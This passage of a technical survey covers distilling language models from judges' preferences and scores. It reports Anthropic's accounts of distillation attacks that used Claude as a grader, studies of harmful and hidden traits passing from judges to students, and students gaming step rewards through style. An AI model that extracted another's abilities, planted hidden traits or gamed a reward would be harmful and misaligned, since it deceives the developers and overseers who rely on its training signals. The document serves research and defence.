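| Health questions | 40.4 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative writing | 59.8 | 58.3 | 62.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 72.3 |
| General requests (ArenaHard) | 50.1 | 45.9 | 53.8 |

The gains are small, but DPO did better than SFT on all four tests. With the base version of the model, DPO did better on three, and SFT was slightly ahead on IFEval. The passage was available for both the reference answers and the grading criteria, so the difference doesn't come from one method having a better source. Little information passed through the choices. Picking the best and worst of about 24 usable answers carries at most about 9 bits, so roughly 2,500 questions carry at most about 23,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes.

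The experiments suggest that a student learns more from a strong model's answers than from its judgments when the strong model writes much better answers than the student can. Otherwise, the student may learn more from the strong model's judgments of the student's own answers. Training can also combine the two, as in the runs that used rewards after SFT. *RLSR* (2025), which trains on a reward based on supervised data, reports that SFT followed by such rewards beat SFT alone on two tests of open-ended writing, for three starting models.

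A teacher model may be worse at judging answers than at producing them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, consider a teacher's direct verdicts too biased and inconsistent to use. They instead have the teacher solve each problem several times and treat an answer as correct if it appears in more than 70 per cent of the attempts. The student first trains on the teacher's solutions by SFT. A reward model then learns from the student's own attempts, marked right or wrong against the teacher's answers, and guides the student's further training. On GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, some students ended up better than their teacher. The reward model also learned to rank the teacher's correct solutions above the student's correct ones, so the teacher's text affects the rewards too.

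### Learning from two weak models

A student can also improve from preference pairs when no strong model writes or judges the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the student learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta. Even the better answer can be worse than what the student would have written.

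Geng and colleagues first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer, and they trained it on answers with fewer.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
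| DPO, 3 preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the student's outputs more like the examples. DPO taught the student that more headings are better, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. The last two rows show that the direction of the preference caused this change, rather than DPO itself or the texts.

The same approach also works for general ability. Tülu 3 is an openly published recipe for training chat models. Its preference data starts from 271,000 prompts, with answers from models of up to 72 billion weights. GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the answers with those of two small models from the same family and always labeled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. The table gives averages over 11 tests.

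| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

Some of the improvement is ordinary learning from a better teacher, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5 3B is about level with the student overall, but on MATH it scores 63.1 per cent and the student only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 there is unsurprising. The first row of small-model data is better evidence that a student can learn from weaker models. Qwen2.5 1.5B solves 66.2 per cent of GSM8K problems and the student 76.0, yet training the student to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's raised its score to 79.8.

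In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, all answers from models near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, leaving only those from weaker models. SFT on the preferred answers that remained lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-weight model. None of the preferred answers was better than what it could already write, but its average score still rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

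### Where the information is

The labels in these experiments carry almost no information. Anyone who knows the rule "prefer the larger model" can fill in all 271,000 of them without reading an answer. Someone who didn't know which of the two models was better would need only one bit to determine every label. The student learned from the texts, and the labels only set the direction of the change. In the headings test, flipping that one bit changed the result from 81.1 headings to 1.1.

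More informative labels didn't help much either. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair from Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it agreed with the size rule 80.5 per cent of the time. Each verdict can therefore give someone who already knows the rule up to 0.71 bits of new information, or up to 24 kilobytes over 271,000 pairs. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, though it did better on some tests, including one of truthfulness.

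A short derivation shows how two weak models can point beyond themselves. Suppose one model, $\pi_w$, writes every preferred answer and another, $\pi_l$, writes every rejected one. DPO then amounts to training the student to tell which model wrote which answer. The best evidence for this is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. With unlimited data and a student that can represent the result, DPO's loss is lowest at

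$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the student starts out giving the correct answer to the domino problem, 571, half the time. The larger weak model does so 30 per cent of the time and the smaller one 10 per cent, and all three otherwise answer 243. The larger model is three times as likely as the smaller one to say 571, but only 0.78 times as likely to say 243. Both models are usually wrong, but most of their shared mistake cancels out, so at $\beta = 1$ the student that learns from them ends up answering 571 on 79 per cent of attempts. If the labels were reversed, it would answer 571 on 21 per cent of attempts.

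SFT on the larger model's answers would instead pull the student down towards 30 per cent. DPO can also do this. If the student writes the rejected answers, then $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and at $\beta = 1$ the two cancel and leave $\pi_w$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives this case and concludes that the quality of the preferred answers fundamentally limits DPO. This is compatible with Geng and colleagues' result, because the cancellation needs rejected answers at the student's own level. When a weaker model writes them, the student can end up better than either source.

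In practice $\beta$ is usually much smaller than 1 (Sharma and colleagues used 0.05), so the optimum lies much further in the same direction, and training stops before reaching it. This is consistent with the runaway headings. The formula also amplifies every difference between the two models' answers, including those unrelated to quality.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a much simpler student, a logistic regression that sorts points into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training on the pairs moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. This helps at first if

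$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Errors that both teachers make in equal measure drop out of $s$. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so $s$ is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80 per cent accurate and teachers that are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, at least 90 per cent of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training has to stop in time, because the student eventually picks up the teachers' mistakes.

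Real teachers don't make random errors, and not every pair of models helped. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The student gained more as the difference in average score grew, until the gains levelled off at a difference of about 0.55. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same curve. Improving the preferred answers helped little once they were as good as the student's own. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also found, across 84 trained models, that pairs with small differences in reward work badly. In those experiments, however, results kept improving as the preferred answers got better, as long as the rejected answers were suitable.

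The two pairings that did harm paired the 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. During training, the student became less likely to write either answer in the pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good answers. SFT may be the safer choice for a developer who has only very strong models to draw on.

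### Claude as a grader

Companies have used competitors' strong models both to judge answers and to supply them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from its Claude models. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude, among other things, as a reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria.

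Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek but doesn't say how many were for grading. Others included reasoning tasks and requests for uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive answers. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces text for a student model to copy. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had each returned a score from 1 to 10, the scores would hold at most about 500,000 bits, or 62 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training needed about 35 times as many rewards as there were exchanges.

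*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a reply in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that so few exchanges probably had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. It says Claude was very unlikely to have been scoring answers during a live training run, because the requests were spread over so many accounts. It also points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, and using another model as the judge doesn't reduce that computing.

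The small number of exchanges is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek could have used the grades to train its own reward model, which could then have scored any number of attempts. Huang and colleagues got measurable gains from about 2,500 pairs, though these were a few points on a small model. Anthropic gives no before-and-after results for any model that DeepSeek trained with Claude's grades, so its account confirms the practice but doesn't show how much ability DeepSeek's models gained from it.

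Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and Xiaomi, had Claude judge answers while also collecting its text for training. In one of Zhipu's campaigns, Claude mainly graded answers from another American company's model. This resembles the original Tülu 3 recipe, in which one strong model's verdicts decide which of the other models' text the student should learn from. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no separate figure for grading.

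Defences against copying may protect a model's text better than its judgement. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model, but a score is just as useful without the reasoning behind it. Other defences, such as banning the accounts involved, work against training on either text or scores. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the company's newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent.

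A grader can also provide much more information than a score. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people can prompt a grading model to explain its criteria and how it finds and weighs errors, then train another model on the explanation.

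## Unintended traits passed on by a judge's scores

A developer who uses a strong model as a judge to train another model, the student, wants the student to learn which answers are good without picking up the judge's other preferences. Experiments in 2026 tested whether the student picks them up anyway. A judge instructed to love an animal scored lists of numbers or invented words that the student had written, and in many cases the student's own preference moved slightly towards that animal.

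### Traits hidden in number lists

These experiments build on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a list of numbers. The researchers train a student model on those answers by SFT and ask it about the trait. The lists never mention cats, yet the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, as in the reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" quoted in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

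A list of ten three-digit numbers can hold about 100 bits, which is plenty of room for a hidden signal. Even an extremely weak signal in each list can add up over many lists. Suppose the instruction to love cats raises the share of the teacher's numbers that start with a 7 from 10 to 11 per cent. Each number then provides less than a thousandth of a bit of evidence about the instruction, but 10,000 lists of ten numbers provide about 78 bits. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and unfiltered sampling, no other instruction fits the lists better than the teacher's.

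Real teachers leave traces of this kind. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as in the originals but in no meaningful order. In small Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In OLMo models they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so the signal there depended more on the order of the numbers.

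A teacher can pass on a harmful trait just by scoring text the student wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, such as medical advice. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B students on harmless prompts. The teachers gave coherent but harmful or untruthful answers on 83.3 per cent of the test prompts, and the student did so on 6.7 per cent before this training. SFT on the teachers' answers, with the harmful ones filtered out, raised the student's rate to 57.6 per cent. On-policy distillation, in which the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored each token, raised it to 67.2 per cent. Discarding the student's harmful answers before each update did not prevent the transfer. When the training prompts were mathematics problems, the rate reached only about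 25 per cent with either method.

A preference label or a single score per answer is a much narrower channel than a score for every token.

### Preference labels from a biased judge

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen 2.5 7B continue lists of numbers, with five attempts at each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. It didn't say which list it liked. Instead, Magistrali and colleagues computed how much the instruction changed the probability that the judge would have written each list:

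$$\Delta s = \log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{list}\mid\text{loves cats}) - \log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{list}\mid\text{neutral})$$

For each prompt, the highest-valued list became the preferred answer and the lowest-valued the rejected one. The student then trained on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO.

Two comparisons helped isolate the effect of the labels. In the control, a neutral judge chose the pairs based on the probability it assigned to each list. In the swapped condition, the student trained on the biased judge's pairs with every label reversed. If the labels carry the preference, the normal student should show a stronger preference for the animal than the control student, and the swapped student should show a weaker one.

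Magistrali and colleagues then asked each student, in 50 wordings, to choose its favourite of five animals, and averaged the probability it gave to the judge's animal. The table gives the changes relative to the control. Magistrali and colleagues don't state the unit, which is presumably percentage points.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Gap between the two | SFT on a biased teacher's lists |
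|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | +4.64 |

All six changes from labels go in the predicted direction. The normal and swapped students saw the same lists, so the gap between them must come from the direction of the labels. When each is measured against the control, labels had a larger effect than a teacher's text only for lions. Magistrali and colleagues say this was also true for cats, but they compare the gap between two opposite label treatments with the effect of a single text treatment.

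The effect was close to zero for pandas. The normal student gave pandas a higher probability than the swapped student in 52 per cent of the wordings, compared with 82 per cent for cats and 96 per cent for lions. The published margins of error cover only the choice of wordings, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. After a second round of labelling and training, the gap between the two students grew for all three animals when the students trained by SFT on the preferred lists, but shrank for all three under DPO.

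The effect became unreliable when the judge compared two lists and answered with a letter, as a grader normally would. With the instructed copy of Qwen as judge, the normal student favoured the judge's animal more than the swapped student did in 0 per cent of the wordings for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas. These figures are below half, so the preference mostly moved the wrong way. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

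The judge's scores determine which two of the five lists the student trains on and which of the two is preferred. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst list from five, so each pair can carry up to $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. Over 30,000 pairs, that makes at most about 130,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per sample, which is too low because it leaves out the choice of which two lists to use.

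### Scores from a judge during reinforcement learning

Subtracting the neutral judge's score removes everything the biased and neutral judges agree on, which makes the trait unusually easy to pick up. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) estimate that this shared part makes up 96 to 99.6 per cent of the judges' effect in their own experiments. They kept this part and trained students with GRPO on a single judge's full score.

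The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They generated groups of eight lists, made up of invented words or of numbers such as 3.41. The judge was the student's own starting model, which Kim and Choi had either instructed or fine-tuned to love one animal. Each list's reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. Lists that broke the format or contained the animals' names got the lowest reward in their group.

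Training on such rewards changes a student for many reasons unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi always compared two runs. Both began with the same weights and prompts, but one judge loved sloths, for example, and the other loved lemurs. Let $B$ be the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 statements about favourite animals, and let $\Delta B$ be its change over 80 training steps. The transfer is

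$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\right)$$

In one set of eight paired runs, $B$ rose by 0.050 on average under the sloth judge and fell by 0.097 under the lemur judge, which gives a transfer of about 0.073.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the student produced too few valid lists, and repeated each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of runs. They found transfer in 17 combinations at a false-discovery rate of 5 per cent, meaning that no more than about one in twenty such findings should be flukes. An eighteenth narrowly missed this threshold. In all 18, the student moved towards the judge's preference, and in six of them it wrote only numbers. With a looser test, the student moved significantly towards the judge's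 preference in 22 combinations and against it in two, when chance alone would produce about 2.3 in each direction.

The effects are small. A transfer of $S$ means that the two students' relative preference for the animals differs by a factor of $e^{2S}$, so a transfer of 0.035 is a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. Across the 18 cells, transfer ranged from about 0.011 to 0.082, or ratios of 1.02 to 1.18. When Kim and Choi had students from twelve cells name an animal, no cell showed a reliable change after correction for the number of tests.

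To test whether the judge's preference caused the transfer, Kim and Choi repeated two of the cells with both judges scoring every list, then trained both students on the average of the two scores. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still moved about as far from their starting models and wrote valid lists as often, so removing the difference between the judges' scores stopped the transfer but not the rest of the training. Each test used only eight pairs of runs, but together they are good evidence that the difference in rewards carries the trait.

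### Four stages from judge to answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them.

The first is emission, in which the judge's trait affects its scores. This was detected in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their favourite animal's name, and naming an animal in the instruction also made them favour larger or smaller numbers. Changing "love" to "hate" preserved most of the number preferences, so these came mainly from the mention of the animal rather than the attitude towards it.

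In the second stage, absorption, the scores have to favour lists that push the student towards the trait. For each list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges give it. Let $k(c)$ measure how much making the list more likely also raises the student's preference for the first animal. To a first approximation, one training step changes the transfer by

$$\Delta S \;\propto\; \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

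Suppose a list gets an advantage of 0.6 from the sloth judge and 0.5 from the lemur judge, so $d$ is 0.05. If $k$ is positive, the list pushes the sloth judge's student slightly further towards sloths than the lemur judge's student. If $k$ is negative, the sloth judge pushes its student away from sloths. A judge's scores can therefore show a strong preference and still have no effect if positive and negative values of $k$ cancel out.

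The third stage, transfer, is the accumulation of these pushes over many steps. The student's lists change as it trains, and $d$ and $k$ change with them, so absorption measured before training predicts transfer only roughly. Across 35 cells, this measure, averaged over several judges with the same preference, had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer. The cell with the strongest positive absorption showed almost no transfer.

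In the last stage, behaviour, the changed preference reaches the student's answers. Training may make "sloth" more probable in a fixed sentence without making "Sloth" more probable as the first word of a reply. In one cell with a transfer of 0.060, the probability of the form the student would use in a direct answer hardly changed.

### Whether the judge and student must share a model

Cloud and colleagues attributed subliminal learning to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

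Kim and Choi found similar results with judges. When they replaced each student's judge with a model from the other family, transfer met their criterion in none of the 46 cells. Judges with 8 billion weights also produced no detectable transfer in 16 further tests, even when they came from the student's own family. The new judges' scores still showed their animal preference, but they favoured different lists from the student's own judge, and the correlation between the two sets of preferences was at most 0.12. These results don't rule out a small effect, particularly as several of the original cells needed 16 or more pairs of runs to give a clear result.

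For distillation, a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. They also measured the typical increase in preference among these students.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (points) |
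|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

In on-policy distillation, where the student received the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without adapters, so subliminal learning can't be purely a side effect of LoRA, despite what the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests.

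Choosing a judge from another family may therefore reduce the risk, but the evidence doesn't show that this eliminates it. Some cues are common to many models. For example, Kim and Choi found that judges from both families favoured invented words containing letters from the animal's name.

### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

A fondness for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges instructed to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. The paired judges loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words and numbers, and the judges scored nothing else. The experiment had 12 cells, with 40 pairs of runs in each.

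Three of the Llama cells showed weak absorption before training and no transfer at any point. The other nine cells all began to move in the direction that absorption predicted. By the end of training, six cells showed clear transfer, but in two of these it was opposite to the judge's trait. In one of those two, the student whose judge loved rudeness described itself as less rude than the student whose judge loved politeness.

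A Qwen student trained with a judge that favoured harsh answers became more likely to describe itself as harsh, and a judge that favoured rude answers had a similar effect. Kim and Choi measured this from the probabilities of possible answers. In the three cells where the choice implied by those probabilities moved with the judge, it moved by at most one percentage point. They report a large standardised effect of 0.95 for the harsh judge, but this is the average shift divided by its variation between pairs of runs, so it is large because the small shift was consistent. They didn't test whether the students were ruder or harsher to users.

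Kim and Choi warn that the same could happen in ordinary reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. But their judges rewarded each list by how likely they were to write it themselves. Many graders write out a score or a verdict, and the only test of written verdicts covered here, by Magistrali and colleagues, gave inconsistent results. The students were also very small, and their task gave the judge no real difference in quality to reward. It remains unknown how much of a trait would pass through written grades for useful work.

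### Why few bits don't keep traits out

These experiments give a reason to doubt that training on a teacher's judgments can pass on its mathematics without its mannerisms, as had seemed possible. Judgments carry little information, which limits how much a model learns from the teacher but not whether it learns mathematics or mannerisms.

The rewards in Kim and Choi's experiment carried little information, but easily enough to convey a preference. In two cells of the experiment, they replaced each group's scores with fixed values that kept only the order of the eight lists, and transfer didn't detectably change. A ranking of eight lists carries at most 15.3 bits, so a whole run, with 32 groups in each of 80 steps, supplied at most about 39,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Picking out one animal from 1,000 takes only 10 bits. The student model already has the concept of a sloth and can express a liking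 for one, so the rewards don't have to teach it either.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture at MIT, describes subliminal effects as drawing out tendencies that the model already has. Rewards can improve a model's mathematics in much the same way, by making it use a good strategy more often. Both changes take few bits, so a limit on the number of bits passed to the model can't block one and allow the other. Such a limit does keep out detailed knowledge that the model lacks, such as the founding dates of a thousand villages.

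Repetition averages out features unrelated to the reward, but it doesn't filter out these traits. If a judge consistently gives slightly higher scores to lists with certain letters, more attempts make that connection clearer. For these traits, the source of the reward matters more than its size. A program that only compares an answer with 571 can't pass on a preference for an animal, although it can still reinforce habits that happen to go with correct answers.

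### Checking for hidden traits

The trait leaves traces in the scores, so developers can look for it before training. Kim and Choi propose giving the judge a list of named dispositions, each with its opposite, and measuring emission and absorption on a sample of the student's own answers. In their 12 cells for rude, harsh and persuasive judges, this method identified the three that would show no transfer and the direction in which the others would first move. It did not predict the later reversals, and it can't detect a disposition missing from the list.

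Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method that doesn't need a list. It freezes the model and trains a set of numerical vectors, used in place of a written instruction, to make the training data as probable as possible. It then asks the model to put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number lists written by animal-loving teachers, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. Seven methods that searched for an instruction without this step never named it. SALVE often found the trait even in data that hadn't changed a student's preferences, so testing the student would not have revealed it.

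The method also worked on preference data. Hu and colleagues took 25,000 pairs from a public dataset of 740,000, selected so that training on them would make a model sycophantic or misaligned. The pairs appeared unrelated to either trait. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction from which another model could identify the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic instructions.

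SALVE's descriptions can include invented details, and one recovered instruction about flattery also contained unrelated remarks about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on data deliberately built to carry a trait, not on scores from reinforcement learning.

If a student picks up an unintended trait, further training may remove it. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, and the students' rates of harmful answers fell to nearly the original model's. This worked even when the teacher only scored the students' own text, token by token.

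## Feedback that carries more than one number

A strong model can give a student more than a pass or fail without writing the answers itself. It can grade them on a scale, mark each step, criticise them in words or compute a probability for every token. Suppose the student's attempt at the domino problem has 1,000 tokens in 20 steps. The table gives the most information each kind of feedback could carry about that attempt.

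| Feedback on one answer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Pass or fail for each of 20 steps | 20 bits |
| A written criticism of 150 tokens | about 150 bits |
| A score from 1 to 10 for each token | about 3,300 bits |

The figure for criticism assumes roughly 1 bit per token of text. If learning depended mainly on the number of bits, the methods lower in the table would produce larger gains and need larger adapters to store what the student learns.

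### How much better one answer is

The cheapest addition to a preference label is the size of the difference. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, had a strong model score both answers in each pair and trained a small reward model to reproduce the gap. With $r$ for the reward model's score and $s$ for the strong model's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]-\big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

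Two answers that the strong model scores 9 and 3 should end up 6 apart, and two that it scores 9 and 8 should end up 1 apart, even though both pairs would get the same win/lose label.

RewardBench tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's win/lose labels scored 70.3 per cent. Adding preference strength, meaning how much better the judge considered the preferred answer, raised the score to 72.7. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, it raised the score from 71.8 to 75.7. The complete method reached 79.5 with GPT-4o and 80.2 with Qwen, but the rest of the improvement came from the strong model's text. The strong model rewrote weak answers to make closer pairs, and the reward model also trained on answers the strong model had written. Preference strength therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gain with GPT-4o and nearly half with Qwen.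 When Zhou and colleagues trained chat models against the complete version, win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were about 2 to 3 points higher than with ordinary labels. They didn't train chat models using preference strength alone, so its separate effect on those models is unknown.

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, take the extra information from inside the teacher, a larger model that has already gone through DPO. Their method, TVKD, treats the teacher's raw scores for the next token, $Q(s,a)$, as estimates of how well an unfinished answer $s$ will turn out if token $a$ comes next. The value of the unfinished answer is then

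$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

which is high when the teacher has many promising ways to continue. TVKD adds the change in this value at each token to the student's DPO loss.

This feedback is computed at every token, but it reduces to a single number per pair of answers, the difference between their final values. The changes over a whole answer add up to its final value minus the value of the prompt, and both answers share the prompt. The difference sets how far apart training has to push the two answers. Kwon and colleagues also cite a theorem that such a term leaves the best possible student unchanged. For answers of finite length, the theorem requires every answer to have the same final value, and then the term would vanish from the loss. Any benefit must therefore come from changing which student is best under the loss.

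The benefit was modest. On MT-Bench, a Llama student with 1 billion weights scored 3.97 with TVKD and 3.70 with plain DPO, while its teacher scored 5.74. With a second dataset, the student's scores were 3.98 and 3.77. In three other teacher-student pairings, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.11.

It isn't clear that the teacher's values measure preference at all. They identified the preferred answer in 26 per cent of pairs, which is better than the 20 per cent for raw log-probabilities but far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Kwon and colleagues also didn't test weak or badly matched teachers. TVKD needs the teacher's raw token scores, while *RM-Distiller* can use a closed model because it needs only scores and text.

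### A reward for each step

A judge that grades each step could pass the lines that set up the domino problem and fail the one that cuts the rectangle into five blocks. Developers usually train a separate model as the judge. It estimates the probability $q_t$ that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives $r_t=\log q_t$ as one possible reward. A policy gradient then bases each token's advantage on the rewards from its own step onwards, so a low reward for step 12 lowers the advantages of tokens in steps 1 to 12 but not in later steps.

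People can label the steps used to train a reward model that scores each step of a solution, but this is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, an early alternative, has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by whether those attempts reach the known answer. These labels bring in no more outside information than the answer key contains. The step-by-step detail comes from extra computation, as it did in AlphaGo Zero's search. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists later methods that need no step labels and sometimes no final answers.

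In theory, step rewards can turn an exponential search into a short one, but only if the judge can tell whether any given unfinished solution can still succeed. Real judges fall well short. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that students can learn to earn nearly perfect step scores, partly through style, without becoming more accurate. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried several ways of dividing solutions into steps and tested rewards from a language model, from fixed rules and from the student's own uncertainty. None of these worked on either of its two datasets at any of three model sizes. Where a plausible reward existed, it suited only one kind of problem, such as linear algebra.

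Adding up the rewards also encourages the student to pad its solutions. If every step gets 0.8, a six-step solution earns 4.8 and a twelve-step solution earns 9.6. Adding up the logarithms of the rewards reverses the incentive, because each extra step can only lower the total. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, describes valuing a solution by its lowest future step reward instead of the sum. Padding then gains nothing, and good steps can't make up for a bad one.

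In Gernitis's experiment, summing step scores caused problems well before accuracy collapsed. The code treated each new line as a step, so even a normal answer had many rewards to add up. The spread of the advantages peaked at about nine times its level under token scores, on average at training step 28, when answers were still short. Answers reached the length limit only around step 70, and accuracy collapsed around step 79. Because the oversized updates came before the padding, a better division into steps might have prevented the failure.

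### Training on written criticism

A critic could respond to an incorrect attempt at the domino problem with "You assumed that no domino crosses a cut". This sentence is about ten tokens long and contains the missing idea. The difficulty is turning it into a change in the student's weights.

One solution makes the student its own teacher. The student writes an answer $y$ and a critic writes feedback $f$. The same model then computes probabilities for the tokens of $y$ again, this time with $f$ in its prompt. With the criticism available, it should give a lower probability to the words that begin cutting up the rectangle. Training moves the student's ordinary probabilities towards these, with $\bar\theta$ for a frozen copy of the weights:

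$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

The student computes a separate correction for every token from the criticism it receives. By the data-processing inequality, these corrections can't contain more of the critic's knowledge than the criticism did. The method therefore passes more bits than step rewards but fewer than a real teacher's token scores, although its updates look as dense as those from a real teacher.

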